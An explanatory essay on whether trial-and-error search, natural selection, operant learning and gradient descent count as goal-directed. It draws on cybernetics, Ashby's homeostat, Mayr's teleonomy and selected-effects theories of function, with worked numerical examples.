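# Is trial-and-error search goal-directed, and does gradient descent qualify?

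## What are trial-and-error search and gradient descent, and what is being asked about them?

Trial-and-error search is any process that produces variants, keeps some of them because of how they turn out, and then repeats. Natural selection is an example, and so is an animal learning which lever brings food. Gradient descent is the usual method for training neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image recognisers. It repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network by a small step in the direction that reduces a chosen measure of error fastest.

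These processes produce things that look made for a purpose, such as eyes suited to seeing, habits suited to getting food, and programs suited to answering questions. Yet no step involves foresight of the result. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a process is goal-directed, meaning aimed at an outcome, or is a mechanism that happens to end somewhere. Gradient descent is a new and slightly odd case in this dispute, because people write down its target as a formula before the process starts.

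### Vary, test, keep

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell named the general scheme "blind variation and selective retention". Something produces alternatives, something tests them, and something preserves the ones that pass, so that the next round begins from there. Campbell was writing about creative thought, but he called the process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge" (quoted in *Universal Selection Theory*). *Universal Selection Theory* concedes that this claim may be true by definition. If a genuine increase in knowledge means going beyond what anyone already knows, then nobody can pick out the right attempt in advance, and no discovery could count against the theory. In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell recommend the same form of explanation for fit in general, meaning any case where a thing matches the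 conditions it has to deal with.

Blind variation is variation produced without regard to which variants would succeed. It does not have to be random. Someone who opens a combination lock by trying 000, 001, 002 and so on follows a fixed order, but the attempts are blind because that order has nothing to do with which number opens the lock. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out that Campbell never required the variations to be random. Simonton had equated blind with random in earlier work, and now calls that change unwarranted. Campbell did not define blindness precisely. He gave examples and a few criteria, and years later tried the word "unjustified" instead, which did not catch on.

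Simonton also measures how "sighted" an idea is, using the product *p* × *u* × *v*. Here *p* is the probability that a person produces the idea straight away, *u* is how useful it turns out to be, and *v* is how much the person knew about that usefulness beforehand, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Typing in a password one knows scores 1. A lucky guess at a password has *u* = 1 but *v* = 0, so it scores 0.

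Trial and error does not require blind variation, according to Principia Cybernetica's *The trial-and-error method*. The variation can be made with or without foreknowledge, as long as the bad trials are then eliminated and the good ones kept. The success of evolutionary theory shows that blind variation is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

In natural selection the variants are organisms. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) gives a standard list of conditions: members of a species differ in their traits, offspring tend to resemble their parents in those traits, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Suppose that some hares in a cold valley have thicker coats than others. More of them live long enough to breed, and their young inherit the thick coats, so the next generation contains more thick-coated hares. Deaths from cold serve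 as the test, and inheritance preserves the variants that pass, without anyone running the test.

An animal learning to press a lever goes through the same steps within its lifetime. It presses, sniffs and scratches at whatever is in its box, and after one lever drops food, it presses that lever more often. In 1911 Edward Thorndike stated this pattern as the law of effect: behaviour with good results becomes more frequent, and behaviour with bad results less so. Psychologists in the tradition of B. F. Skinner call the process operant conditioning, and American Scientist's *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* describes a rewarding consequence as one that makes further responses, such as a bird's pecks at a key, more probable. The animal becomes more likely to press the lever again, but the presses do not reproduce as organisms do.

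That difference matters in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012), which argues that the literature on brains mixes up two senses of "selection". The Darwinian sense, taken from the biologist John Maynard Smith, requires entities that multiply and pass on their own kind with occasional variation. Fire multiplies, but it has no heredity, so fires do not accumulate adaptations. George Price, a theorist of evolution, wanted a much more general sense, in which selection occurs whenever the amounts of things after a process depend non-randomly on their properties before it. He thought his equation described tuning a radio as readily as evolution. Learning to press a lever is selection in Price's sense but not in Maynard Smith's. Broadly understood, a selection process is any process in which variants persist or multiply because of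 their effects, and natural selection is one case.

A program can do the same with a list of numbers. It adds a small random amount to each number and scores the altered list. If the score is better, the program keeps the new list; otherwise it goes back to the old one and tries again. Programmers call this hill-climbing, and it can get stuck on a list that no small change improves, even when a better one exists. Evolution strategies are a related method that scores a batch of altered copies in each round. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to language models with billions of adjustable numbers. In each round, their program made 30 copies of the model, added different random noise to every number in each copy, and scored the copies on arithmetic puzzles. It then averaged the 30 sets of noise, weighting each by its copy's score (with below-average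 copies counting negatively), and shifted the model by the result instead of keeping any one copy. The accuracy of one model with about seven billion numbers rose from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent. "Keeping" can therefore be a matter of degree, which makes the boundary of trial and error less sharp than the three-step scheme suggests.

### Gradient descent

A neural network is a very long formula. Numbers go in (the pixels of a photograph, or text in coded form), the network multiplies and adds them through many layers, and other numbers come out, such as a probability for each possible next word. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its parameters, and training changes them. To train the network, its designers need a loss, which is a single number, computed from the network's outputs, that is high when the outputs are bad by some chosen standard.

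The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. To bring the loss down, the training program steps the opposite way:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes this step as the operation that all standard deep learning optimisers repeat, with various refinements.

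An example with one parameter, *w*, shows how gradient descent works. The loss is (*w* − 3)², which has its minimum of zero at *w* = 3, and the gradient is 2(*w* − 3). If *w* starts at 0, the gradient is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes *w* to 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the steps continue as follows.

| Step | *w* | Gradient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −4.8 | 5.76 |
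| 2 | 1.08 | −3.84 | 3.69 |
| 3 | 1.46 | −3.07 | 2.36 |

Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so *w* is about 2.68 after ten steps and never exactly reaches 3. On this loss, every step is an improvement if the learning rate is below 1. A rate of 1.1 instead moves *w* from 0 to 6.6, where the loss is 12.96, and each later step lands even further from 3.

A mutate-and-keep rule can be applied to the same loss. The program adds a random amount to *w*, typically about 0.5 in size and as likely to be negative as positive, and keeps the result only if the loss falls. From *w* = 0, a change of −0.4 gives a loss of 11.56, so the program rejects it; a change of +0.5 gives 6.25, so the program keeps it. About half of the first tries are rejected because they move *w* away from 3, and the share rejected grows as *w* gets closer to 3. At *w* = 2.9, only changes between 0 and 0.2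 reduce the loss, and if the random amounts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16 per cent of tries fall in that range. Gradient descent has no rejected tries because it uses the slope to choose the direction before each step. However, averaging over many random tries can recover something close to the gradient.

One advantage of the mutate-and-keep rule is that it needs only the score, while gradient descent needs a loss whose slope the program can calculate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies for this reason. The reward there depends on how two separate outputs relate, a model's answer to a question and a second answer about the first, and ordinary gradient training handles such a comparison badly.

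Gradient descent also uses only the slope at the current point, so on a curve with several valleys it can settle in a shallow one. Which valley it reaches depends partly on the learning rate. Dive into Deep Learning runs it on a wavy curve with a deep, narrow valley near 7.27 and a shallower, wider one near −1.83. Starting from 10, a learning rate of 0.5 leads to the deep valley. With a rate of 2, the steps are too long for it to stay there, and it ends up in the shallow one.

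Training methods also differ in where the feedback comes from. In supervised learning, the training program compares each output with a right answer. In reinforcement learning, it has only a score, which Gureckis Lab compares to a school grade that goes up or down with the quality of the work. Reinforcement learning can be combined with gradient descent, and often is. In the usual methods for language models, the model produces several responses, a program scores them, and a gradient step makes the better-scoring kind more probable. Qiu and colleagues contrast these methods, which explore by trying different actions, with evolution strategies, which explore by trying different parameters.

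### Whose goal?

The question "does gradient descent have a goal?" can be about the search process that changes the parameters, the trained system it produces, or the designer who chose the loss. An answer about one settles nothing about the others.

Dog breeding shows how the goals of the person running a search can differ from those of the search itself and of what it produces. A farmer wants a safe flock, and each year mates the dogs whose flocks lost the fewest lambs. The goal of a safe flock belongs to the farmer. Whether the series of matings and births has any goal beyond the farmer's is open to argument. The resulting dog may be attached to the sheep or may just enjoy barking at strangers, but it has no interest in the farmer's yearly count of lost lambs. The farmer's rule for choosing dogs can also fail to match the farmer's goal. If some dogs lost no lambs because wolves never visited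 their field, the rule favours lucky dogs, just as a badly chosen loss function can favour outputs that nobody wanted.

Darwin's theory describes a process like selective breeding, but without a breeder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains that the struggle for existence in effect selects, much as breeders choose which animals reproduce. So in natural selection, only the process or the organism could have a goal, unless one adds a creator. With the lever-pressing animal, the search goes on inside the creature whose goals are in question, so the process is harder to separate from its product. Gradient descent resembles breeding more than it resembles natural selection or the animal's learning, because it has a designer who has written down the criterion.

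Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, draw the same distinctions for machine learning. They use "purpose" for what something has been optimised to do and "goal" for what it itself optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in the bottle, but this purpose is derived, since the cap has it only because someone made or used it for that end. The cap has no goal in their sense. On their definition, an optimiser must search internally through possibilities for those that score high on an objective that it explicitly represents. They class learning algorithms as optimisers, since these search among possible parameters, and say that image classifiers in general are not. They call the criterion used in training the "base objective" and the criterion that a trained system may come to use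 in its own internal search the "mesa-objective", and distinguish both from what the programmers intended. Because their definition locates a goal in internal structure, someone who thinks that reliably reaching an end is enough for having a goal, or that a goal requires desire, will classify the same cases differently.

We can explain why *w* moved from 0 to 0.6 in the one-parameter example in two ways. A mechanistic explanation uses only prior states and laws, in this case that the slope at 0 was −6 and that the rule subtracts 0.1 times the slope from *w*. A teleological explanation refers to the outcome that the step serves, so it says that *w* moved to 0.6 in order to bring the loss down. Skinner favored the mechanistic kind for both evolution and conditioning, writing that "Selection replaces purpose" (reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 11*, 2019).

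## Is a process goal-directed if it keeps reaching the same end?

On several accounts, whether a thing is goal-directed depends only on its current behavior: how it moves, how it responds when knocked off course, and where it ends up. Its history doesn't matter, and it needs no desires or foresight, so these accounts can apply to trial-and-error search. They are also easy to test, because anyone can push a thing and watch whether it gets back on course.

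### Feedback from a target

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the essay *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, to this work. The essay was central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. It defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event.

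Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and they reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next. A torpedo that homes on the sound of a ship turns left when the ship is to its left, and stops turning when the ship is straight ahead. A clock is not purposeful in their sense, although someone designed it for a purpose, because its movement tends towards no particular final condition. Nor is a gun, since a person can aim it at a target but can also fire it at random. They classed a frog's strike at a fly as purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is too fast for any signal from the fly to correct it.

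Feedback can also push a machine away from its goal. If a machine chasing a moving light overshoots, the larger error produces a larger correction, and the swings can grow until the machine misses altogether, much as *w* moved further from 3 when the learning rate was 1.1. Feedback doesn't require the future to act on the present, because the torpedo's present error steers it. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw no conflict between teleology in their sense and determinism.

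The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that these definitions are far too broad. The essay he was criticizing counts any change of an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a still object is behaving if other things move around it. The essay also leaves "correlation" undefined, and Taylor took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, a stone that rolls downhill and stops against a wall has reached a goal, because it now stands in a definite relation to the wall. Requiring feedback narrows the definition, but perhaps not by much. Taylor restated negative feedback as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing, and this arguably happens to a child's swing every time it rises.

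His more lasting objection was about which final condition counts as the goal. He doubted anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on human purposes. We say the torpedo is aimed at the ship because navies want to sink ships, but its movements are equally consistent with its goal being the loudest noise in the water. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, complaining that there was little in their paper "to which he does not emphatically object". In a rejoinder, he tied purpose to desire and belief. If he was right, the torpedo has no purpose of its own, and neither does any search process that lacks desires.

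### Returning and arriving

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, gave an account of goal-directedness that doesn't require a signal from the goal. In his account, a system is directed towards some condition of the whole, such as a steady temperature, if other parts compensate when a change in one part would by itself destroy that condition.

Blood sugar is a good example. According to *Design for a Brain*, by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952), the concentration of glucose in the blood should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. If it drops below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stored glycogen into glucose. A falling level also stimulates the appetite. If the level rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin and the liver takes glucose out of the blood. Above 0.18 per cent, the kidneys also excrete some glucose.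 Together, these changes in several organs keep the concentration roughly constant.

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, report that Nagel's later version rests on two conditions, persistence and plasticity. The biologist Daniel McShea adopted both terms and defined them in ways that are easy to check. Persistence is returning to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity is finding that course from many different starting points. Ashby quotes an example from the psychologist William McDougall that illustrates both. A guinea-pig placed on a lawn runs back to its hole. If someone pushes it another way, it turns back, whereas a billiard ball stays where the last push left it. If something blocks the guinea-pig's path, it tries to get round.

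McShea's "field theory" adds that a goal-directed thing sits inside something larger, which he calls a field, that directs it. A field is physical, extends over a wide area, and stays stable for a long time compared with the movements of the thing inside it. A sea turtle returning to the beach where it hatched uses the earth's magnetic field. If a current carries it away, the magnetic field is present at the new place too, so the turtle can correct its course from there. Rosenblueth and colleagues would explain the torpedo by the loop that runs from its sensor to its rudder and back, whereas McShea emphasises the sound that spreads out from the ship and surrounds the torpedo. He offers the theory as a generalisation about known cases, not as a definition. A car could in principle reach a destination by following a fixed list of turns with no outside guidance, but one small error early on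 would stop it from getting there.

The theory explains how a thing can behave as if its future were guiding it, since the field is there all along. Its claim that the field alone supplies the direction is less convincing. Two turtles that hatched on different beaches can swim through the same magnetic field and go to different places, because each imprinted on its own beach when young. McShea's example of a restaurant's neon sign raises the same difficulty. The sign draws drivers to the restaurant and moths to the sign itself, while a coyote keeps away from both. McShea accepts that a field's effect depends on what is inside it, but then the goal depends on both the field and the creature, and an observer who knew only the field could not work out the goal.

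### The marble in the bowl

McDougall's contrast depends on the billiard table being flat. A marble released anywhere on the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and it returns there if someone nudges it. It is therefore both persistent and plastic, but few people would say that it has a goal. Similarly, a cup of tea left on a table approaches room temperature whether it starts hot or iced. Drawing on Nagel, Beni and Friston point out that any process that restores an equilibrium, natural or artificial, would then have to count as goal-directed.

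In their 1943 essay, Rosenblueth and colleagues allowed only "active" behaviour to be purposeful, meaning behaviour for which the object itself supplies the energy. This rules out the marble, whose energy comes from gravity and from whoever lifted it. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird controls energy that stays outside it. By this definition, a vulture gliding down to a carcass would have no purpose, so the source of the energy seems to be the wrong test.

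Nagel added a different requirement, that the variables that compensate for each other be independent. Without the mechanism that links them, any value of one could occur with any value of the other. The marble fails this requirement because its distance from the centre fixes the force on it. At a small distance *x* from the centre of a round bowl of radius *R*, a force of about *W* × *x* / *R* pushes a marble of weight *W* back towards the centre. Nagel's example of a system that meets the requirement was an engine with a governor, a device that reduces the supply of steam or fuel as the engine speeds up. Without the governor, the supply valve could be wide open at any speed.

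This sorts the two cases as Nagel wanted, but it depends on which parts we imagine removing. While the governor is attached, the engine's speed fixes the position of the valve, much as the marble's displacement fixes the force on it. The speed and the valve can vary independently only if someone takes the governor off, but someone could also turn the bowl upside down, and then the same displacement would push the marble outward. McShea objects that the governor obeys natural laws as completely as the marble does, and that no principle separates mechanisms that merely follow laws from mechanisms that do something more. A defender of Nagel could answer that the governor is a separate part, which can stick or wear out while the engine keeps running. That is a real difference in how the engine is built, but someone who only watched the engine would not see it.

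In *The Idea of Teleology*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1992) distinguished processes by what drives them. He called a process "teleomatic" if natural laws alone carry it to its end. A river reaches the sea, a falling stone hits the ground, hot iron cools and uranium decays. These processes have an endpoint, but Mayr denied that they have a goal. He called a process "teleonomic" if a program makes it goal-directed, and he defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. A migrating bird has such a program in its genes and nervous system, but the marble does not. The program is a material thing that exists before the process begins, so again nothing in the future has to act on the present.

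Two critics, Nagel and Eve-Marie Engels, replied that the distinction fails. A dropped stone falls predictably, they argued, so we could also say that it is programmed to fall. Mayr answered that being predictable does not make a process programmed. A stone that falls in the mountains may kill a walker, but nobody would say that it was programmed to kill. In his view, what marks goal-seeking is a mechanism that starts the behaviour. Feedback helps a creature reach its goal more precisely, but he did not think it was the essential feature.

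His account gives the right answer for the marble, but it has other difficulties. The definition of a program already contains the word "goal", so we need some other way to tell whether stored information leads to a goal or just to an endpoint. Mayr also said that biologists infer a program from the behaviour of whatever carries it, but behaviour was supposed to be insufficient. He also wavered over machines, first counting loaded dice as teleonomic because someone had fixed them to produce a wanted result, and later demoting human artefacts to analogues. Yet he held that where a program comes from is irrelevant to whether it is one, and that biological programs are strictly equivalent to those of information theory. It is hard to see how a computer running a program could then be only an analogue.

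McShea argues that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and he accepts that the marble is slightly goal-directed. This removes the counterexample, but then we need to know what the degrees measure. If they measured only persistence and plasticity, the marble would score extremely high, since it returns from every point in the bowl on every trial, and a guinea-pig is less reliable than that. McShea suggests that a full measure might also include how complex the field is and how precisely the thing follows its course. The animal would probably score higher than the marble on that measure, but mostly because of complexity, and McShea would still have to explain why a more complicated route to an end makes something more directed at that end.

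Beni and Friston propose another scale, based on how far into the past and future a system's internal model reaches. Something that can model the results of actions it has not yet taken can have goals in the full sense, but the weather, which has no such model, cannot. This scale matches ordinary judgement better, but it relies on what is inside the system, so it is no longer based on behaviour alone.

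### A machine that resets itself

In the 1940s Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that did almost nothing but search by trial and error. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to how far its magnet had swung from the centre, and the currents it received pushed on its own magnet through coils. Moving one magnet therefore moved the others, which in turn affected the first.

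Whether the machine settled down depended on its settings, which determined the direction and strength of each unit's effect on the others. With some settings, the magnets moved to the centre and resisted any push away from it, while with others a small push grew until the magnets swung outwards faster and faster. To let the machine change its own settings, Ashby gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions, which made 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. He took the values at these positions from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swung to about 45 degrees, a relay closed and the unit's switch stepped from one position to the next until the magnet came back within that limit.

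The switches stepped through these values in a fixed order, so the variation was blind, like trying a combination lock from 000 upwards. The machine kept no record of which settings had failed. A setting stayed in place only because nothing triggered the switch to move on.

In one test, Ashby connected a single unit back to itself and reversed the connection while it was running. The magnet swung out past the limit, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to be stable. He reversed the connection again, and this time three new settings failed before a fourth brought the magnet back to the centre. He then tied two of the magnets together with a light glass fibre so that they had to move as one, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The machine became unstable and stepped through new settings until it reached a stable one. When he removed the fibre,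 that setting was no longer stable.

Such a search can be slow. If a fraction *p* of all settings is stable, and each reset picks from all of them at random, the search takes 1/*p* tries on average, which is two if half the settings are stable and a thousand if one in a thousand is. Ashby noted that stability becomes harder to achieve as a system gains parts and feedback.

The homeostat passes the tests of persistence and plasticity at two levels. With a good setting in place, its magnets return to the centre after a push, as the marble does. If the setting stops working, the machine keeps changing it until the magnets return again. Ashby compared the homeostat with an aircraft's automatic pilot. If someone connects an ordinary automatic pilot to the wing flaps the wrong way round, it makes every roll worse until the aircraft crashes. A homeostat connected the same way would make the roll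 worse only until it reached its limit, and would then change its settings until it found one that levelled the aircraft. The marble has no way to make this second kind of correction, so it rolls away if someone turns its bowl over.

However, Ashby also saw that this difference depends on what an observer counts as part of the system. An observer who watches only the magnets sees one pattern of movement after another fail until one lasts. If the observer also watches the switches, they see a single machine following one fixed set of rules throughout. Ashby conceded that this larger system does not differ essentially from an ordinary stable one. The homeostat then settles much as a marble does in a bowl, though in a far more complicated way.

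The other accounts disagree about the resetting. The relay responds when a magnet is too far out, but the size and direction of the error don't affect which setting comes next, so this is feedback only in a thin sense. The resetting meets Nagel's requirement more clearly, since without the relay any switch position could occur with any position of the magnet. For Mayr the machine is an artefact and so at best an analogue, and a table of random values is hardly a set of instructions for reaching the centre. McShea counts physical boundaries as fields, because the skin of a balloon guides the atoms inside it when someone moves the balloon. The 45-degree limit also acts as a boundary, but it is part of the machine rather than something surrounding it, so his theory fits awkwardly.

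One way to tell whether the goal lies in the resetting or in the limits is to change only the limits. Suppose a technician left the switches, the random values and the stepping as they were, but rewired the relays to close while the magnets are near the centre and open when they are far out. The machine would then discard the settings that hold its magnets near the centre and keep those that drive them outwards. The resetting makes the machine persistent, but the limits determine which end it persists towards, and Ashby chose the limits. Nobody has to choose an animal's limits, because blood sugar below about 0.06 per cent starves its tissues. Nothing comparable happens to the homeostat when a magnet passes 45 degrees. Its limit has a derived purpose, which is to represent the conditions an animal needs to survive.

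### Which end is the goal?

When the homeostat settles, its magnets are near the centre, its relays are open and its switches have stopped. The machine returns to all three conditions after a disturbance and reaches them from many starting points, so persistence and plasticity alone cannot show which one it is directed at. Wedging a relay open while a magnet is swinging outwards can separate some of them, because the switch then stays still and the machine does not bring the magnet back. By the behavioural tests, the resetting is directed at an open relay, and it brings the magnets back only while the relay works.

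Behavioural accounts can settle questions of this kind, such as how large a disturbance a process can recover from, how wide a range of starting points leads to the same end, and which of two ends it follows when the two no longer coincide. We can run the same experiments on evolving populations and on neural networks in training. But behavioural accounts cannot establish that the homeostat with the wedged relay has gone wrong. Its switches have stopped with the relay open, as they always do, and its present behaviour supplies no standard for calling this a failure. Ashby's reasons for fitting the relay would supply one. For an organ or a habit that nobody designed, the standard would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from the history that explains why it is there.

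## If a thing is kept because of its effects, does it have a purpose?

A heart that stops pumping has failed, but its current behaviour alone doesn't show that. Behavioural accounts had the same problem with the homeostat whose relay someone had wedged open. In historical accounts, the standard comes from what earlier hearts did. They pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them live long enough to breed, and that is why there are hearts today. Pumping is therefore what a heart is for, even when it can no longer pump.

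On these accounts, a purpose requires a history in which some things stayed or multiplied because of what they did, with no need for foresight or a signal from a target. Trial-and-error search always produces such a history, so if the accounts are right, the things it keeps have purposes.

### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

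- X is there because it does Z.
- Z results from X being there.

Bees have stingers today because earlier stingers protected colonies, and those colonies left more bees with stingers. A stinger can therefore meet the first condition without being produced by its own sting, so the condition does not require an effect to come before its cause, though it may seem to. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, credits the biologist Francisco Ayala with explaining this clearly in 1970.

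Wright's formula does not mention natural selection, and in 1976 Christopher Boorse showed that too many things satisfy it. Suppose a laboratory hose leaks poisonous gas, which knocks out any scientist who comes to mend it, so the leak remains. The leak is there because it knocks out scientists, and knocking them out results from the leak being there. The leak meets both of Wright's conditions, but hardly anyone would say that its function is to knock out scientists. Garson adds the example of a stick in a stream that the water pins against a rock, where backwash from the stick helps to hold it in place.

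Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan, working independently in the early 1980s, dealt with such cases by restricting the formula to things that were selected. On their selected-effects theory, the function of a trait is roughly the effect that led selection to favour it over alternatives. Neither Boorse's leak nor the stick was selected over alternatives with different effects, so neither has a function on this theory.

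Boorse's example can easily include rival leaks, though. A laboratory might have twenty leaking hoses, ten leaking water and ten leaking gas. A scientist works along the row, mends every water leak, and passes out at every gas leak. By evening only the gas leaks remain, because they made the scientist pass out. This story has variants, a test, and a difference in what survives, but the gas leaks seem no more purposeful than Boorse's single one. Millikan can still exclude them, because in her theory a thing has a function of its own only if it belongs to a lineage whose members are copies of earlier members, and leaks do not copy themselves. Her theory therefore needs the copying requirement to exclude these leaks, and Garson's later theory drops that requirement.

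### Keeping without copying

*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) starts from three requirements for a theory of function, all of which a theory based on past selection meets. First, it should separate functions from lucky accidents, since a nose helps its owner breathe and holds up glasses, but only breathing is its function. Second, it should make sense of biologists who cite a function to explain why a trait exists, as when they say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Third, it should allow a trait to have a function that it cannot perform, as with a broken arm.

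Garson then considers an animal that could run, jump or pull a lever, and that learns by trial and error to pull the lever for food. We can correctly say that it now pulls the lever because pulling brings food, which explains its present behaviour by an effect of its earlier pulls. The example also meets the other two demands. If the lever squeaks, the squeak is an accident and not what pulling is for, and if the dispenser jams, pulling fails to perform its function. The animal's ancestors never encountered a lever, so this function is new.

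The first pull had no function, because no earlier pull had brought food. If a second animal pulled levers in exactly the same way because of a blow to the head, its pulling would have no function either. A behavioural test would show no difference between the two animals.

Millikan accepted that this kind of learning creates functions, because she regarded each pull as a copy of an earlier one. Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, agrees that behaviour varies, repeats itself, and recurs more or less often depending on how the surroundings respond. But "copy" may be the wrong word, because the animal may simply have several dispositions, one of which lasts while the others fade. The philosopher Justine Kingsbury made this into an objection, which Garson and Papineau (2019) try to answer in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*. When someone weighs two hypotheses,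 accepts one and drops the other, Kingsbury considers this sorting rather than selection, because neither hypothesis has reproduced.

Garson and Papineau reply that functions don't require reproduction. Garson argues that people usually accept the selected-effects theory because it meets the three demands, and that a process that merely retains some things over others meets them too. Anyone who accepts the theory for that reason therefore has no grounds for insisting on copying. He concedes that someone who accepts it for another reason, for example because biologists just mean "evolved by natural selection" when they say "function", can resist the argument. In his generalised theory, a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that made it multiply more than its alternatives in a population (differential reproduction) or last longer than they did (differential retention).

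Garson's main example of retention without copying is the synapse, the junction through which one neuron acts on another. The evidence comes from experiments on kittens in the 1960s. According to Garson, most neurons in the relevant layer of a normal kitten's visual cortex respond to both eyes. If an experimenter covers one eye from birth, most of these neurons come to respond only to the open eye over the next few months, and this continues after the cover comes off. If the experimenter covers both eyes, the neurons remain as responsive to both as they would normally be, so lack of use cannot explain the lost response to a single covered eye. The researchers inferred that synapses from the two eyes compete, and that activity in those from the open eye eliminates the others. Garson concludes that a surviving synapse has gained the function of carrying visual information to the rest of the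 brain, because doing so caused it to survive in place of a competing synapse.

Neuroscientists disagree about how common such competition is, and Garson does not claim that every change in the brain creates functions. Under Hebb's rule, if one neuron often activates another, the connection between them grows stronger. If no rival connection loses out, Garson holds that this only amplifies a function that was already there. (The same restriction would matter for neural networks, where training adjusts connections without obviously making them compete.)

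Garson and Papineau describe a simplified case that combines the lever and synapse examples. A rat enters a place containing edible red things and inedible blue things. One of its neurons fires at red things and another at blue things, and both have synapses on a third neuron that starts the rat eating. The rat gets food when it bites a red thing but not when it bites a blue one, so the synapse from the "red" neuron stays and the one from the "blue" neuron disappears. The surviving synapse now has the function of causing the rat to eat, because that effect is why it was kept.

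Millikan has another way to give functions to new synapses, which Roloff defends in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. A chameleon's skin has the function of producing whatever colour matches its background. If the chameleon sits on something whose shade none of its ancestors met, its skin has the function of producing that shade, and the colour has the function of hiding the animal. Similarly, natural selection could have given brains the function of fitting their connections to their surroundings, and each new connection would derive its function from that function. Garson finds this roundabout because it first denies functions to synapses and then gives them back by another route. Roloff answers that it adds nothing to the basic theory, because skin that has the function of matching its background already has the function of turning green on a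 green leaf.

When an animal learns the wrong lesson, whether something has gone wrong with its learning depends on whether the function of the learned behavior comes from the animal's own history or from natural selection. Artiga, discussing an argument by the philosopher Carolyn Price, describes a mouse that eats blackberries on a morning when acid rain has fallen on them. She gets sick and learns to avoid blackberries, although they are the most nutritious fruit in her diet. If we look only at her own learning, nothing went wrong, because illness taught her to avoid blackberries just as it would have taught her to avoid a poisonous plant. Price concludes that the standard must come from natural selection, which gave mice the ability to learn to avoid poison. Artiga accepts that learning always develops functions that natural selection supplied, but thinks some learning also creates new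 ones.

Garson allows for a similar conflict in drug addiction. Connections in an addict's brain may be functional by the standard of the process that kept them and dysfunctional by the standard of natural selection. This seems a reasonable description of both cases, but it means that the question "What is this habit for?" has no answer until we say which selection process we mean.

### Why don't rocks have functions?

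If the theory doesn't require copying, it must account for cases like rocks on a beach, where waves wear away the soft rocks sooner and the hard ones remain because they are hard. Small stars outlast large ones in a similar way. In 1972, the philosopher William Wimsatt declined to define function by selection, partly because of such cases.

Garson answers that the rocks do not form a population, because members of a population affect each other's chances of lasting or multiplying. One rock's survival does not affect another rock a few metres away. In his examples, the things that gain functions do affect each other. An animal cannot run while it is pulling a lever. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, but two weeks later only one does, so when one neuron keeps its connection, the others lose theirs.

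Neander objected that rocks in a pile grind against each other, and that the hard ones help to wear down the soft ones. In reply, Garson borrows a measure called linkage from John Matthewson:

linkage = pairs that affect each other ÷ all possible pairs

Garson imagines ten rocks stacked in a flat pyramid, with rows of four, three, two and one. Of the 45 possible pairs of rocks, 18 touch, so their linkage score is 0.4. He suggests either counting a group as a population only if it scores well above 0.5, or treating being a population as a matter of degree that depends on the score. Either way, the rocks are at best a weak example of a population.

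But smaller piles have much higher linkage. Without its bottom row, the pyramid has six rocks and nine contacts out of 15 possible pairs, so its linkage is 0.6. Without the next row, it has three rocks that all touch each other, and its linkage is 1. Hardness would then become a function of rocks as the pile shrinks, which cannot be right. The twenty hoses raise a similar problem. If a scientist who passes out at one hose has less time to mend the others, each gas leak helps the others last. Garson counts helpful interactions as well as competitive ones, so the hoses form a closely linked population.

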